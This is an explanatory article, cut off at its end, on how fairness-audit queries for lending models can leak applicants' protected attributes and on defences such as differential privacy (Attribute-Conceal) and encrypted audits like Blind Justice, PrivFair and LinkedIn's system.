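The estimates can be badly wrong. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is 70% group a, the poor one is 70% group b, and each has 100 applicants. The true gap in approvals is 40 percentage points, but if the compliance team assigns every applicant to their neighbourhood's larger group, it will measure a gap of 100 points. Fairness queries can leak only the labels the team holds, so here they would leak its mistakes too. The leak is most serious when the labels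 come from people stating their own race.

### How one changed decision reveals a group

Suppose the test data contain five people. Ana, Ben and Cal belong to the advantaged group, and Dee and Eli do not. The developers know everyone's features and every decision their model makes, but not who is in which group.

Their model approves Ana and Dee. They ask for its statistical parity gap, then submit a second model that makes the same decisions except that it approves one more person:

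| Approved | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Dee | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Ana, Dee and Ben | 2/3 | 1/2 | +1/6 |
| Ana, Dee and Eli | 1/3 | 2/2 | −2/3 |

Approving Ben moves the gap by +1/3, because he is one of three advantaged people. Approving Eli moves it by −1/2, because he is one of two disadvantaged people. The developers can learn the person's group from the sign of the change alone, and the number of people in that group from its size.

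A single query can reveal a person's protected attribute. If a model approves only Ben, its gap is +1/3, and if it approves only Eli, its gap is −1/2. A compliance team might question a model that approves only one person. Two models that differ in one decision look much less suspicious, since they are almost equally accurate and developers often compare slightly different versions.

### Recovering everyone's group

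The same idea works for a whole dataset. Let h(xⱼ) be the model's output for person j, N₁ the size of the advantaged group and N₀ the size of the disadvantaged group. The statistical parity gap is then

SP = h(x₁)v₁ + h(x₂)v₂ + … + h(xₙ)vₙ

where vⱼ is 1/N₁ if person j is advantaged and −1/N₀ if not. The developers know all the outputs, and the compliance team tells them SP. Only the v's are unknown, and they appear in the equation without squares or products, so the score is linear in them. Each query adds another equation. With n people, n queries are enough to find every v, as long as the models' outputs vary enough that no equation merely repeats what the others imply.

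To get this variation, developers can start with an ordinary model and make one variant for each person, changing only that person's decision. The method has trouble with people who have identical features, because every model must treat them alike. Developers can learn whether two such people belong to the same group, but if they belong to different groups, the scores don't show which person is in which.

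Developers need fewer queries when one group is small. Hamman and colleagues use compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. The developers first pretend that everybody is advantaged and calculate the scores this would produce. Any difference from the real scores must come from the N₀ people they have put in the wrong group. They then look for the smallest set of corrections that explains all the differences. The number of queries required is roughly proportional to

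N₀ log(n/N₀)

Compressed sensing also needs varied models. Models that made random decisions would vary enough, but they would be useless for lending. Hamman and colleagues instead took a normal model's estimates, which range from 0 to 1, and added a random amount between -0.1 and 0.1 to each.

They tested this on Adult, a set of US census records, by predicting who earned more than $50,000. They kept only White and Black people, about 10% of whom were Black, and left race out of training. When the compliance team gave exact answers, the developers recovered race as follows:

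| People in the test data | Queries | Recovery of race |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

The last column averages the shares of White and Black people whose race the developers identified correctly, so random guessing would score about 50%. The 40 models had an average accuracy of 86.2% and differed little.

Fairness scores can reveal a protected attribute even when the smaller group is not tiny. In German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, 31% are women, and 800 queries were enough to recover everyone's gender.

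These experiments calculate the gap from the models' estimates. If the compliance team scored only final approvals and refusals, adding up to 0.1 to an estimate would not change the decision for people far from the cut-off, and this version of the attack would largely fail. Developers could still change individual decisions on purpose, as in the example with Ben.

The attacks also require developers to know who is in the test data. A compliance team could keep a separate test set to itself, so that developers could not match the scores to particular people's decisions. Hamman and colleagues warn that a different test set may not represent the population the developers trained the model on. This objection is weaker if the team sets aside a random sample of the same applicants, but that leaves the developers with less data.

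### Would rounding or a limit on queries help?

One lender interviewed by Black and colleagues limits how often developers can run its automatic bias tool, because it worries that enough runs would become "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information". Developers could realistically make many queries, since a few firms build thousands of candidate models when they search for a less discriminatory alternative. But even a limit of two queries would not protect Ben if the answers were exact.

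Rounding the answers helps against an attack on one person. Suppose a lender tests its models on 100,000 applicants, 10,000 of them in the smaller group. Approving one more person changes the gap in approval rates by about +0.001 or −0.01 percentage points, depending on the person's group. If the compliance team rounds the gap to the nearest tenth of a point, the developers will usually see no change.

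An attacker could still combine many rounded answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains a 2003 result by Dinur and Nissim about databases that answer counting questions, such as how many people with certain features have a secret trait. In a database of n people, if each count is wrong by much less than √n, an attacker can recover nearly everyone's secret by asking a number of random questions proportional to n. With unlimited questions, an attacker could recover 80% of the secrets even if the answers were off by 5% of the dataset.

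For 100,000 applicants, √n is about 316. Rounding the gap to a tenth of a point adds an error equivalent to miscounting at most about 5 people, which is far too small to rule out this attack. But the developers would need about 100,000 queries. Rounding and a strict query limit together would therefore make both attacks difficult, without guaranteeing anyone's privacy.

### What absolute scores and equal opportunity scores leak

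A compliance team might report the size of a gap but not its direction. In the example, a model that approves only Ben would score 1/3, and one that approves only Eli would score 1/2. The developers could test each person this way and sort all five into a group of three and a group of two.

If the groups are the same size, every model that approves one person gets the same score, so the developers can instead submit models that approve two people at a time. With three people in each group, the score is 2/3 if the two are in the same group and 0 if they are not. Sorting everyone into groups takes at most n queries.

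The absolute scores do not show which group is advantaged, but this is often easy to find out. The developers may know that the disadvantaged group is smaller, or they may already know one person's race and can work out everybody else's from it.

An equal opportunity score cannot reveal the group of someone whose true label is unfavourable, because the metric counts only people whose true label is favourable. Among the 20 loan applicants in the earlier example, 12 would repay. Approving one more of them moves the equal opportunity gap by +1/8 or −1/4, which reveals the person's group. Approving one of the eight who would default does not move it. If the compliance team also reports the gap in false positive rates to measure equalized odds, the defaulters lose this protection, because that gap counts them.

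### Leaking and inferring

Developers can also guess protected attributes from proxies, such as gender from weekly working hours, without asking the compliance team anything. Hamman and colleagues call this inferring, and distinguish it from leaking, in which developers learn the attribute from answers the compliance team calculated using the real data.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) defends a similar distinction. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows a man smokes can infer he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, and they would support the same conclusion if he had never taken part. Likewise, an estimate of a woman's race from her surname and address may change when she moves, because it depends on a general pattern and not on her own record. The change of +1/3 in the example,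 by contrast, comes directly from Ben's record.

The distinction helps decide what a compliance team is responsible for, but it may not matter much to the person whose attribute a developer discovers. Preventing leaks would do little to protect the borrowers whose gender Kelley and colleagues predicted from other features.

It can also be hard to tell how much a leak adds to what could already be guessed. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found that several attacks that try to recover people's attributes from a trained model's outputs were no better than guessing from correlations. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) objects that such guesses require outside data that closely resemble the original records. With less suitable data, attacks on the model could do better than guessing. The 63% recovery from 25 queries may be no better than what developers could infer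 from the other features in Adult, but recovering everyone's race clearly is better.

Developers can combine the two methods. When the model approved Ana and Dee, its gap of −1/6 was possible only if they belonged to different groups. A developer who guesses from Ana's postcode that she is advantaged can therefore conclude that Dee is not, even if nothing in Dee's own features suggests it. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022) presents a general method for doing this. The method starts with an attacker's guesses about the training data and changes them as little as possible to fit what the attacker knows about the model's fairness. It changes the least confident guesses first where it can. The corrected guesses were significantly more accurate than the originals.

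### Is answering a fairness query neutral?

Hamman and colleagues ask whether answering fairness queries is a neutral way to comply with the law, or whether it violates privacy and the rules on protected attributes once developers have enough answers to identify people. They do not answer this question, and they also leave open whether it would be a violation to infer an attribute or to combine inference with queries.

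One argument for neutrality is that queries are meant to find bias, and most developers will never try to solve the equations. A developer who has identified nobody cannot treat anybody differently because of their race. This is a reasonable defence against an accusation of intentional discrimination, but it works less well for privacy, because a sufficient set of exact scores contains the same information as a list of everyone's race. A compliance team that emailed such a list to the developers would have disclosed it even if nobody opened the file.

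For European lenders, a set of scores from which developers can calculate people's race could itself count as sensitive data under the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling and the access limits in Article 4a. A compliance team could avoid this problem by adding enough random noise to the scores it gives developers, as Attribute-Conceal does.

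## How does Attribute-Conceal hide the attributes, and what does it cost?

With Attribute-Conceal, the compliance team adds random noise to each fairness score before sending it to the developers. If there is enough noise, the developers cannot tell whether approving Ben moved the gap by +1/3 or approving Eli moved it by −1/2. But the noise also makes it harder to see whether a model is fair. How much noise the team needs depends mainly on how many queries the developers make and how large the smaller group is.

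### What does the guarantee promise?

Hamman and colleagues base the method on differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. The guarantee usually covers a person's whole record, but here it covers only the protected attribute, because the developers already know everyone's features and true outcomes. Two test datasets are neighbours if the only difference is that one person, say Ben, is in the advantaged group in one and the disadvantaged group in the other.

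Let S and S′ be neighbours, M(S) the noisy scores for dataset S, and T any set of possible scores. The method is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every T,

Pr[M(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ T]

A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger privacy and more noise. Suppose the developers know everyone's group except Ben's, and think he is equally likely to be in either. The noisy scores can then make them at most this confident about his group:

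| Epsilon | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |
| 100 | Practically 100% |

*Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) explains that the guarantee still holds after any later calculation with the scores, so the developers cannot weaken it with a cleverer attack. However, the developers can still guess Ben's group from his postcode.

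Epsilon adds up across queries. Ten answers with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of 1, so a compliance team has to limit the total.

### How much noise does a score need?

The noise has to mask the effect of one person's attribute on the score. The largest possible effect is called the sensitivity, and it can be calculated in several ways.

Global sensitivity is the largest change between any two neighbouring datasets, including ones that look nothing like the real one. For the statistical parity gap, the worst case is a smaller group of two people, one approved and one refused. If the refused person changes group, the approval rate of the smaller group jumps from 1/2 to 1. The rate in the other group can also change by 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of people in the test data, so the global sensitivity is 1/2 + 1/(n − 1). (This assumes that both groups always have at least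 one member.)

The standard Laplace mechanism adds noise with a scale equal to the global sensitivity divided by epsilon. With 1,000 applicants and an epsilon of 1, the noise scale for one query is about 0.50. Half of the answers would be off by more than 35 percentage points, which is too much for most audits.

Local sensitivity starts from the real dataset and asks how far one change could move its score. If N₀ is the size of the smaller group and N₁ the size of the larger one, it equals

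1/(N₁ + 1) + 1/N₀

With 100 people in the smaller group and 900 in the other, the local sensitivity is about 0.011, or 1/45 of the global sensitivity. Bun and Steinke (2019) point out in *Average-Case Averages* that if the noise is set from local sensitivity, its size can itself leak information, because local sensitivity can differ a lot between neighbouring datasets.

*Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) illustrates the problem with the median. In a simple version, five people each have a secret value of 0 or 1, and an organisation publishes the median. If only one person has a 1, the median is 0, and changing one person's value cannot move it. The local sensitivity is therefore zero, so the organisation publishes 0 with no noise. If two people have a 1, one more would raise the median to 1, so the organisation adds noise and almost never publishes exactly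 0. Anyone who knows that exactly one of the first four people has a 1 can work out the fifth person's value by checking whether the published number is exactly 0.

The leak is less obvious with fairness scores. The local sensitivity is about 1/3 when the smaller group has three people and about 1/2 when it has two, so unusually large errors would be a sign that the group has two.

Smooth sensitivity, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced in 2007, avoids this. It is the largest local sensitivity of any possible dataset, after multiplying each dataset's local sensitivity by e^(−β) for every attribute that differs from the real dataset. This value sets the size of the noise. The smooth sensitivities of neighbouring datasets differ by at most a factor of e^β, so the size of the noise reveals very little if β is small.

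### The algorithm

The developers submit m models. The compliance team calculates the true statistical parity gap of each and then the smooth sensitivity of the whole set of queries:

Δ = max{ m/(N₁ + 1) + m/N₀ , e^(−ε(N₀ − 2)/(6m)) × (m/(n − 1) + m/2) }

The first expression is the local sensitivity of the real dataset, multiplied by the number of queries. The second is the discounted sensitivity of the worst dataset, in which the smaller group has shrunk to two people. Hamman and colleagues prove that no dataset in between gives a value higher than the larger of the two.

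The team then sends the developers

noisy gap = true gap + (6Δ/ε) × Z

with a new random Z for each model. Z comes from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are much more common than on a normal curve. Half of the answers are wrong by more than the scale, 6Δ/ε.

With 100 people in the smaller group, 900 in the other and a total epsilon of 1, the noise scales are:

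| Queries | Laplace mechanism | Attribute-Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

For a single query, Attribute-Conceal is a big improvement. Its noise of about 7 percentage points is not much larger than the lender's existing sampling error, which is typically about 5 points for an approval rate measured on 100 random people.

With ten queries, both methods are useless, since the score can only lie between −1 and 1. If the true gap were zero, Attribute-Conceal would give an answer outside this range about nine times in ten. Hamman and colleagues suggest that such answers are rare unless epsilon is very small, but that is not true when developers make many queries. The team could replace impossible answers with −1 or 1 without weakening privacy, but the developers would learn little from a list of −1s and 1s. Fioretto and colleagues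 also warn that forcing noisy numbers into a range can introduce bias.

### Query budgets and small groups

The noise increases so quickly because more queries weaken the discount. With one query, each changed attribute reduces a dataset's weight by about 15%, so a dataset 98 changes away hardly matters. With ten queries, each change reduces the weight by only 1.7%, so the hypothetical group of two people determines the noise, even though the real group has 100.

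At an epsilon of 1, a lender with 100 people in the smaller group and 900 in the other can make four queries before this happens. With both groups ten times as large, it could make about 27, and with both 100 times as large, about 200. Up to that point, the noise grows only in proportion to the number of queries. Even 200 queries would be too few for the firms that build thousands of candidate models.

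The budget also has to cover every query the team makes on the same test data. Attribute-Conceal requires the number of queries in advance, but developers usually test a model, change it and test it again. The team can instead give each query a fixed share of epsilon, which produces the same noise as submitting all the models together. When the budget runs out, the team has to stop answering queries, accept weaker privacy or find new test data.

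The noise is larger when one group is small. With 1,000 applicants, one query and an epsilon of 1, the noise scale is 0.07 if the smaller group has 100 people, 0.31 if it has 20 and 0.79 if it has 10. The audit is therefore least reliable for the groups that are already hardest to study. Fioretto and colleagues describe a similar problem with public funding, where noise added to census data can systematically leave some school districts with less money than they should get.

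### Extreme errors

Cauchy noise occasionally produces very large errors. In the single-query example, about one answer in 24 would be wrong by more than 1, compared with about three in ten million for Laplace noise of the same scale. Bun and Steinke warn that Cauchy noise may be accurate enough for one statistic but can easily give bad answers when an organisation publishes many from the same data. Such extreme values are unavoidable if the noise is scaled to smooth sensitivity and the privacy guarantee has no exceptions.

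Hamman and colleagues also offer a version with Laplace noise. Its guarantee is weaker because it adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which allows for rare failures. In the same example, with δ at one in a million and epsilon just below 1, the scale of the Laplace noise is about 0.21 for one query and 3.7 for ten. Extreme errors are much rarer than with Cauchy noise, but the typical error for a single query is about twice as large.

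Bun and Steinke propose three other kinds of noise with fewer extreme values, also under a weaker guarantee. They tested these on estimating averages, not on fairness scores.

### Results on the Adult data

Hamman and colleagues tested Attribute-Conceal against their own attack on the Adult census records, with as many queries as had revealed everyone's race when the answers were exact. With noise, they report:

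| Test data | Epsilon | Average error, Attribute-Conceal | Average error, Laplace | Recovery of race, Attribute-Conceal | Recovery of race, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 40 queries | 5 | 0.078 | 0.660 | 55% | 57% |
| | 10 | 0.012 | 0.237 | 49% | 43% |
| | 100 | 0.0007 | 0.028 | 67% | 47% |
| 1,000 people, 400 queries | 5 | 0.140 | 0.893 | 52% | 49% |
| | 10 | 0.042 | 0.216 | 52% | 52% |
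| | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.054 | 55% | 49% |

On these figures, Attribute-Conceal mostly keeps recovery close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and its answers are far more accurate than those of the Laplace mechanism. The results with 25 and 300 queries look similar. The smaller test set has only about ten Black people, so identifying one more of them correctly adds 5 points to the recovery rate. Most of the differences between the two methods could therefore be chance, though chance is less likely to explain the 67%.

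The answers are most accurate at an epsilon of 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. It allows one person's race to change the probability of an answer by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) warn that values above about 10 may not protect people meaningfully, according to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*. Any protection at 100 therefore depends on the attack being weak.

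A recovery rate near 50% shows that one attack failed, but it is weak evidence that the attributes are safe, because the developers' attack assumes exact answers and tries to identify everybody at once. A simpler attack, which changes one person's decision and checks how the gap changes, would work better. In the smaller test set, approving one more person raises the gap by about 0.011 if the person is White and lowers it by about 0.1 if the person is Black. An error of 0.0007 would almost never hide that difference, and an error of 0.012, the figure for an epsilon of 10, would usually be too small to hide it.

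### The reported errors do not match the theorem

The errors in the experiments are also much smaller than the algorithm should produce. With 100 people, 40 queries, about ten people in the smaller group and an epsilon of 5, the formula gives

Δ = max{ 40/91 + 40/10 , e^(−5 × 8/240) × (40/99 + 20) } ≈ max{ 4.4 , 17.3 } = 17.3

and a noise scale of 6 × 17.3/5 ≈ 21. Half of the answers should be wrong by more than 21, but the reported average error is 0.078, over 250 times smaller. Forcing the answers into the range from −1 to 1 would not explain this, because nearly all of them would then be −1 or 1, with an average error close to 1. The Cauchy distribution also has no mean, so an average error is a poor summary of it and would tend to be larger than the scale.

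The formulas give these noise scales for the settings in the previous table:

| Test data | Epsilon | Attribute-Conceal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 40 queries | 5 | 21 | 4.1 |
| | 10 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 people, 400 queries | 5 | 194 | 40 |
| | 10 | 79 | 20 |
| | 100 | 0.26 | 2.0 |

The reported Laplace errors are also too small, but by a smaller factor. The average error of Laplace noise equals its scale, so the first row should show about 4.1, not 0.660.

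The formulas also reverse the comparison, since the Laplace mechanism needs less noise than Attribute-Conceal in both test sets at an epsilon of 5 or 10. Attribute-Conceal has a clear advantage only in the last row, where the smaller group has about 100 people and epsilon is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

One possible explanation is that the experiments gave each query the full epsilon instead of dividing it among the queries. The noise scales in the first row would then be about 0.13 for Attribute-Conceal and 0.10 for Laplace. The Attribute-Conceal scale would be closer to the reported 0.078, but the Laplace figure of 0.660 would be far too large. A misprint in the formula is also unlikely, since *Smooth Sensitivity Based Approach for Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2017) gives the same rule for Cauchy noise, with β equal to epsilon divided by six times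 the number of outputs.

The appendix on German Credit leaves the problem unresolved. For 800 queries and an epsilon of 10, it reports an average error of 0.134, while the formula gives a scale of about 127. Hamman and colleagues repeat the formula and the Adult results unchanged in the conference version and do not explain the difference there either.

Their simulations come closer to the formula when both groups are large. With 10,000 people split equally, 1,000 queries and an epsilon of 100, they report an error of 0.010, and the formula gives a scale of 0.024. But when the smaller group has 50 people, they report an error of 0.097, and the formula gives a scale of 13.5.

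This does not undermine the proof that the algorithm is differentially private, but it means the experiments cannot show how much error the guarantee adds. By the formula, a noise scale of 0.078 in the first Adult setting corresponds to an epsilon of about 340, not 5. A compliance team that wants the stated privacy should plan for the noise in the theorem, and if its errors are as small as the reported ones, it should check its code before relying on the guarantee.

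### Adding noise to counts

Later work points to a method that loses less accuracy. Shoham and Ligett (2025), in *Differentially private ratio statistics*, study how to publish a ratio of two counts and mention fairness metrics for lending as one use. Their method adds Laplace noise to each count and then divides. With small samples and a reasonably strict δ, it was more accurate than smooth sensitivity at almost every epsilon they tried.

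A compliance team could apply the same idea to the statistical parity gap. The developers already know how many people each model approves in total, so to calculate the gap they need only the size of the smaller group and how many of its members each model approves. Changing one person's attribute changes each of these counts by at most 1, however small the group is. For m queries, the team can therefore publish the m + 1 counts with Laplace noise of scale (m + 1)/ε, and the developers can calculate the gaps from them.

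In the example with groups of 100 and 900, an epsilon of 1 and half of each group approved, adding noise to the counts would give a typical error of about 0.02 for one query and 0.11 for ten. Attribute-Conceal's typical errors are 0.07 and 5.9. The errors are smaller with noisy counts because the team does not have to allow for a hypothetical group of two. But the noise would still be too large for the small Adult test set, where 40 queries and an epsilon of 5 would mean adding noise with a scale of 8.2 to counts of ten or fewer.

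Shoham and Ligett also find that privacy noise does the most damage where the sample is already too small to support a firm conclusion. In one of their simulations, with counts between 50 and 100 and an epsilon of 1, adding the noise widened the margin of error by only about 20%. That is reassuring for a lender that makes one or two queries, but repeated testing remains a problem.

*Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) develops private scores that measure how far a dataset, rather than a model, departs from a chosen fairness criterion. Developers could use these scores to detect bias in their records before training a model.

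### Adding noise to the attributes

The team can also add noise to the protected attributes. With two groups and an epsilon of 1, it would record each person's true group with a probability of 73% and the other group otherwise. Because the team knows how often it changes a label, it can correct for this when it estimates the gap. In the same example, the typical error would again be about 0.11, but the developers could make unlimited queries if the team used the same altered labels each time. This method is worse than adding noise to the score for a single query, but better than either of the other methods beyond about ten queries.

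LinkedIn uses this kind of noise. It randomly alters the race that some members have reported before it calculates any fairness score, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. They argue that this protects people better than adding noise to the final result, because it hides each person's answer before anyone combines it with other data. LinkedIn also sets minimum group sizes and prohibits some measurements, partly to stop people from comparing two results to learn about one person.

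However, LinkedIn decided not to store the altered labels, because it did not want a lasting record linking members to a race, especially a false one. It deletes the data after each measurement. If a company alters the labels again each time, someone who sees several versions can average out the noise, so each new version uses more of the privacy budget.

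## How do encrypted fairness audits work, and who has used them?

Attribute-Conceal limits what developers can learn from a fairness score, but the compliance team still holds a readable list of everyone's protected attributes. Secure multi-party computation can remove the need for such a list by letting several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. A bank and a regulator could then compute a model's statistical parity gap without either knowing any applicant's race.

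### Splitting a number between two parties

The simplest technique is secret sharing. Suppose Ben belongs to the advantaged group, which he writes as 1, and wants to take part in an audit without telling the bank or the regulator his group. He picks a random digit, say 7, and sends it to the regulator. He subtracts it from his 1 and sends the result to the bank. The arithmetic wraps around at 10, as the hours on a clock do at 12, so 1 − 7 gives 4.

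The regulator has a random digit that has nothing to do with Ben's group. The bank's 4 is no more useful, because Ben would also have sent a 4 if he had belonged to the disadvantaged group (0) and picked a 6. But the two parties can still count. If Ana and Dee do the same as Ben, the shares might look like this:

| | True value | Regulator's share | Bank's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 8 |
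| Ben | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Dee | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total, wrapped at 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Each party adds up its own column, and together they get 5 + 7 = 12, which wraps around to 2. If the model approved these three people, the parties now know that two of them are advantaged, but not which two. With a second count, of the advantaged people in the whole test set, they can calculate the gap.

Adding two hidden numbers takes little computation because each party can do it alone. The parties have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers or find out which is larger, and a model may require millions of these operations.

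### Blind Justice

*Blind Justice*, by Kilbertus and colleagues, uses secret sharing to let a regulator oversee the model of a company, here a bank. Applicants need only a web browser to split their protected attributes between the bank and the regulator. The shares wrap around at 2⁶⁴ instead of 10. The bank also keeps its model secret from the regulator. The system has three functions.

The first is certification. Applicants send their ordinary features to the regulator, and the bank enters its model into the joint calculation. Both parties learn only whether the model meets a fairness limit, a version of statistical parity. If it passes, the regulator receives a signature, a short code calculated from the model. The regulator cannot reconstruct the model from the signature, but any change to the model would almost certainly change the signature.

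The second is training. Applicants now send their ordinary features to the bank, and the two parties jointly solve

minimise L(θ) subject to |Aθ| ≤ c, with A = (1/n) ẐᵀX

θ is the model's weights, L its prediction error, X the table of features for n people, and Ẑ their protected attributes with the average subtracted. A measures how strongly each feature is associated with the protected attribute, and c limits how strongly the model's scores may be associated with it. Because the protected attributes appear only in A, the parties can calculate A once from their shares and keep it split between them. They then adjust the weights in small steps, with a penalty that grows for as long as the model exceeds the limit, and only the bank sees the finished model.

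The third is decision verification, which is meant to detect a bank that gets one model certified and then uses another. An applicant who is refused a loan can ask the regulator to check the decision. The bank enters a model, and the protocol confirms that its signature matches the certified model's before applying it to the applicant's features. If the certified model would have approved the loan, the regulator knows that the bank used a different one. The check can detect this only if someone complains about a decision on which the two models disagree.

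Kilbertus and colleagues timed the system on a laptop:

| Dataset | Training records | Features | Certification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 512 | 24 | 0.25 seconds | 1 minute |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 7 | 0.29 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Adult | 16,384 | 51 | 0.80 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 62 | 0.83 seconds | 51 minutes |
| New York police stops | 65,536 | 23 | 0.77 seconds | 111 minutes |

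The times exclude some preparation that the parties can do in advance. The record counts are all powers of two because ordinary division is very slow in this kind of protocol, while dividing by a power of two is fast. For the same reason, the researchers used straight lines in place of the curve that logistic regression uses to turn scores into probabilities.

These shortcuts reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the datasets, although the researchers measured this with an unencrypted program that imitated the arithmetic. The exception was COMPAS, where the researchers imposed the limit for seven protected attributes at once, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data. The model tended to give everyone a negative prediction, which made it useless even though it satisfied statistical parity, since every group's rate of positive predictions was zero.

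The guarantee depends on the bank and the regulator not colluding. If they combined their shares, they could read every applicant's protected attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the regulator has no reason to do this, which is plausible for an anti-discrimination agency but less so for a consultant paid by the bank. Their proof also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn extra information. The system therefore protects against a bank that cheats after certification, but protecting against one that cheats during certification would require a protocol that needs more computation.

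The bank can still guess race from the features it sees during training. Hiding those features too would only roughly double the computing time, but developers could no longer explore their data or check it for mistakes.

### CryptoCredit and PrivFair

*CryptoCredit* (de Castro, Chen and Polychroniadou, 2020) proposes homomorphic encryption for banks that already have a compliance team. This kind of encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, with results that only the key holder can read. The compliance team encrypts the whole dataset, and the developers train a model on records they cannot read. They also train a second version for each protected attribute, with that attribute as an extra input. The compliance team decrypts the models and checks whether the weight of any permitted feature differs significantly between versions. If so, it treats the feature as a proxy, removes it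 and repeats the process. In a test on the Adult census records, adding age changed the weights for "never married" and "widowed". Merging seven marital categories into two solved this, and accuracy stayed at about 83%. The researchers conclude that the final model is independent of age. That conclusion is too strong, because a logistic regression on the original seven categories also passed the test, so the result depends partly on the type of model. Training one encrypted logistic regression took about 45 minutes, all but three of them spent on a step that keeps long encrypted calculations correct.

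*PrivFair* (Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues, 2022) hides both the model and all of the audit data. The company splits its model between two or three servers, and an outside investigator does the same with the test records. The servers then calculate the fairness scores and send them to the investigator. With a small credit model and 200 people, two servers took about 3 seconds when both were trusted to follow the protocol, and about 4 minutes with protection against a server that cheats. Three servers, of which at most one may be dishonest, took 1.4 seconds without that protection and 6.4 seconds with it. Audits of a larger network, which recognises emotions in photographs, took between 30 seconds with three servers and almost 12 hours with two servers and protection against cheating, for only 56 images. The servers spent nearly all of this time running the network on the images, and less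 than 4 minutes of the 12 hours on the fairness score. Even this network had only 1.48 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Pentyala and colleagues expect the time to grow in proportion to a model's size, so a network 1,000 times larger would need over eight hours for the same 56 images even in the fastest setting. A company can avoid most of this delay by running its own model normally and encrypting only the model's outputs.

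### Why an encrypted audit can still leak

Encryption hides a calculation's inputs, but people can still draw conclusions from the result. Pentyala and colleagues note that their encrypted audit produces the same scores as an ordinary audit. Encryption therefore doesn't make the scores less accurate, but developers who received them could work out which groups people belong to, as they could with unencrypted fairness queries.

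A certificate that reports only "pass" or "fail" reveals less, but it can still reveal a person's group. Suppose the limit for the five people in the earlier fairness-query example is a gap of 0.5 in either direction. A model that approves Ana, Dee and Ben has a gap of 1/6 and passes. If it approves Eli instead of Ben, the gap is −2/3 and it fails. Developers who knew everybody else's group could therefore learn the third approved person's group from the certificate.

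Osoba and colleagues make the same point about repeated audits, and it is why LinkedIn combines encryption with differential privacy. The parties to an encrypted audit can also add noise to the score inside the protocol, before anyone sees it, or limit the number of queries. Encryption hides the data from whoever runs the audit, and these measures limit what people can infer from the result.

### LinkedIn's system

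Organisations have used secure computation to study group differences for some time. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to measure wage gaps by gender and race without any party having to reveal private information. In June 2026, LinkedIn published a detailed account of a system it uses to check its AI models for racial bias.

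LinkedIn's first problem was not knowing most members' race. Only about 6% of its US members have reported theirs in a voluntary survey, and they differ from the rest. About 35% of White members and 33% of Black members who answered held senior roles, compared with 23% and 22% in a random sample of US members whose race LinkedIn estimated. The company tried to correct statistically for the survey's unrepresentative sample, but it could get only the direction of a bias right, not its size.

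LinkedIn therefore estimates race from surname and location with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For a person with surname s in postcode area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum covers all the groups. The numbers come from the 2010 US census. Suppose there were only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname were White and 40% Black. If 0.01% of all White people and 0.04% of all Black people lived in a member's postcode area, the member's probability of being Black would be

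(0.4 × 0.04) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.04) ≈ 73%

The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each group, which is often false. LinkedIn compared the estimates with members' own answers and found that adding first names hardly helped. Leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

LinkedIn does not assign anyone to a single group. The member in the example would count as 0.73 of a Black member and 0.27 of a White member. With pᵢ as person i's probability of belonging to a group and vᵢ as the result being measured, the group's average is

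Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ pᵢ

This avoids labelling individuals, but it can hide much of a disparity. Suppose half of the members have an 80% chance of belonging to group A and the other half have a 20% chance, and that these probabilities are correct. If a system recommends 70% of group A and 50% of group B, regardless of surname or location, the formula gives 63.6% and 56.4%. The audit would report a gap of 7.2 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

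### How LinkedIn's two teams run an audit

Two teams at LinkedIn take part. The testers, who work on responsible AI, prepare the data on race. The product team has the model's outputs. Before the encrypted part begins, the testers randomly alter some self-reported answers, with an epsilon of 4.5. With six racial categories, an answer stays the same with probability

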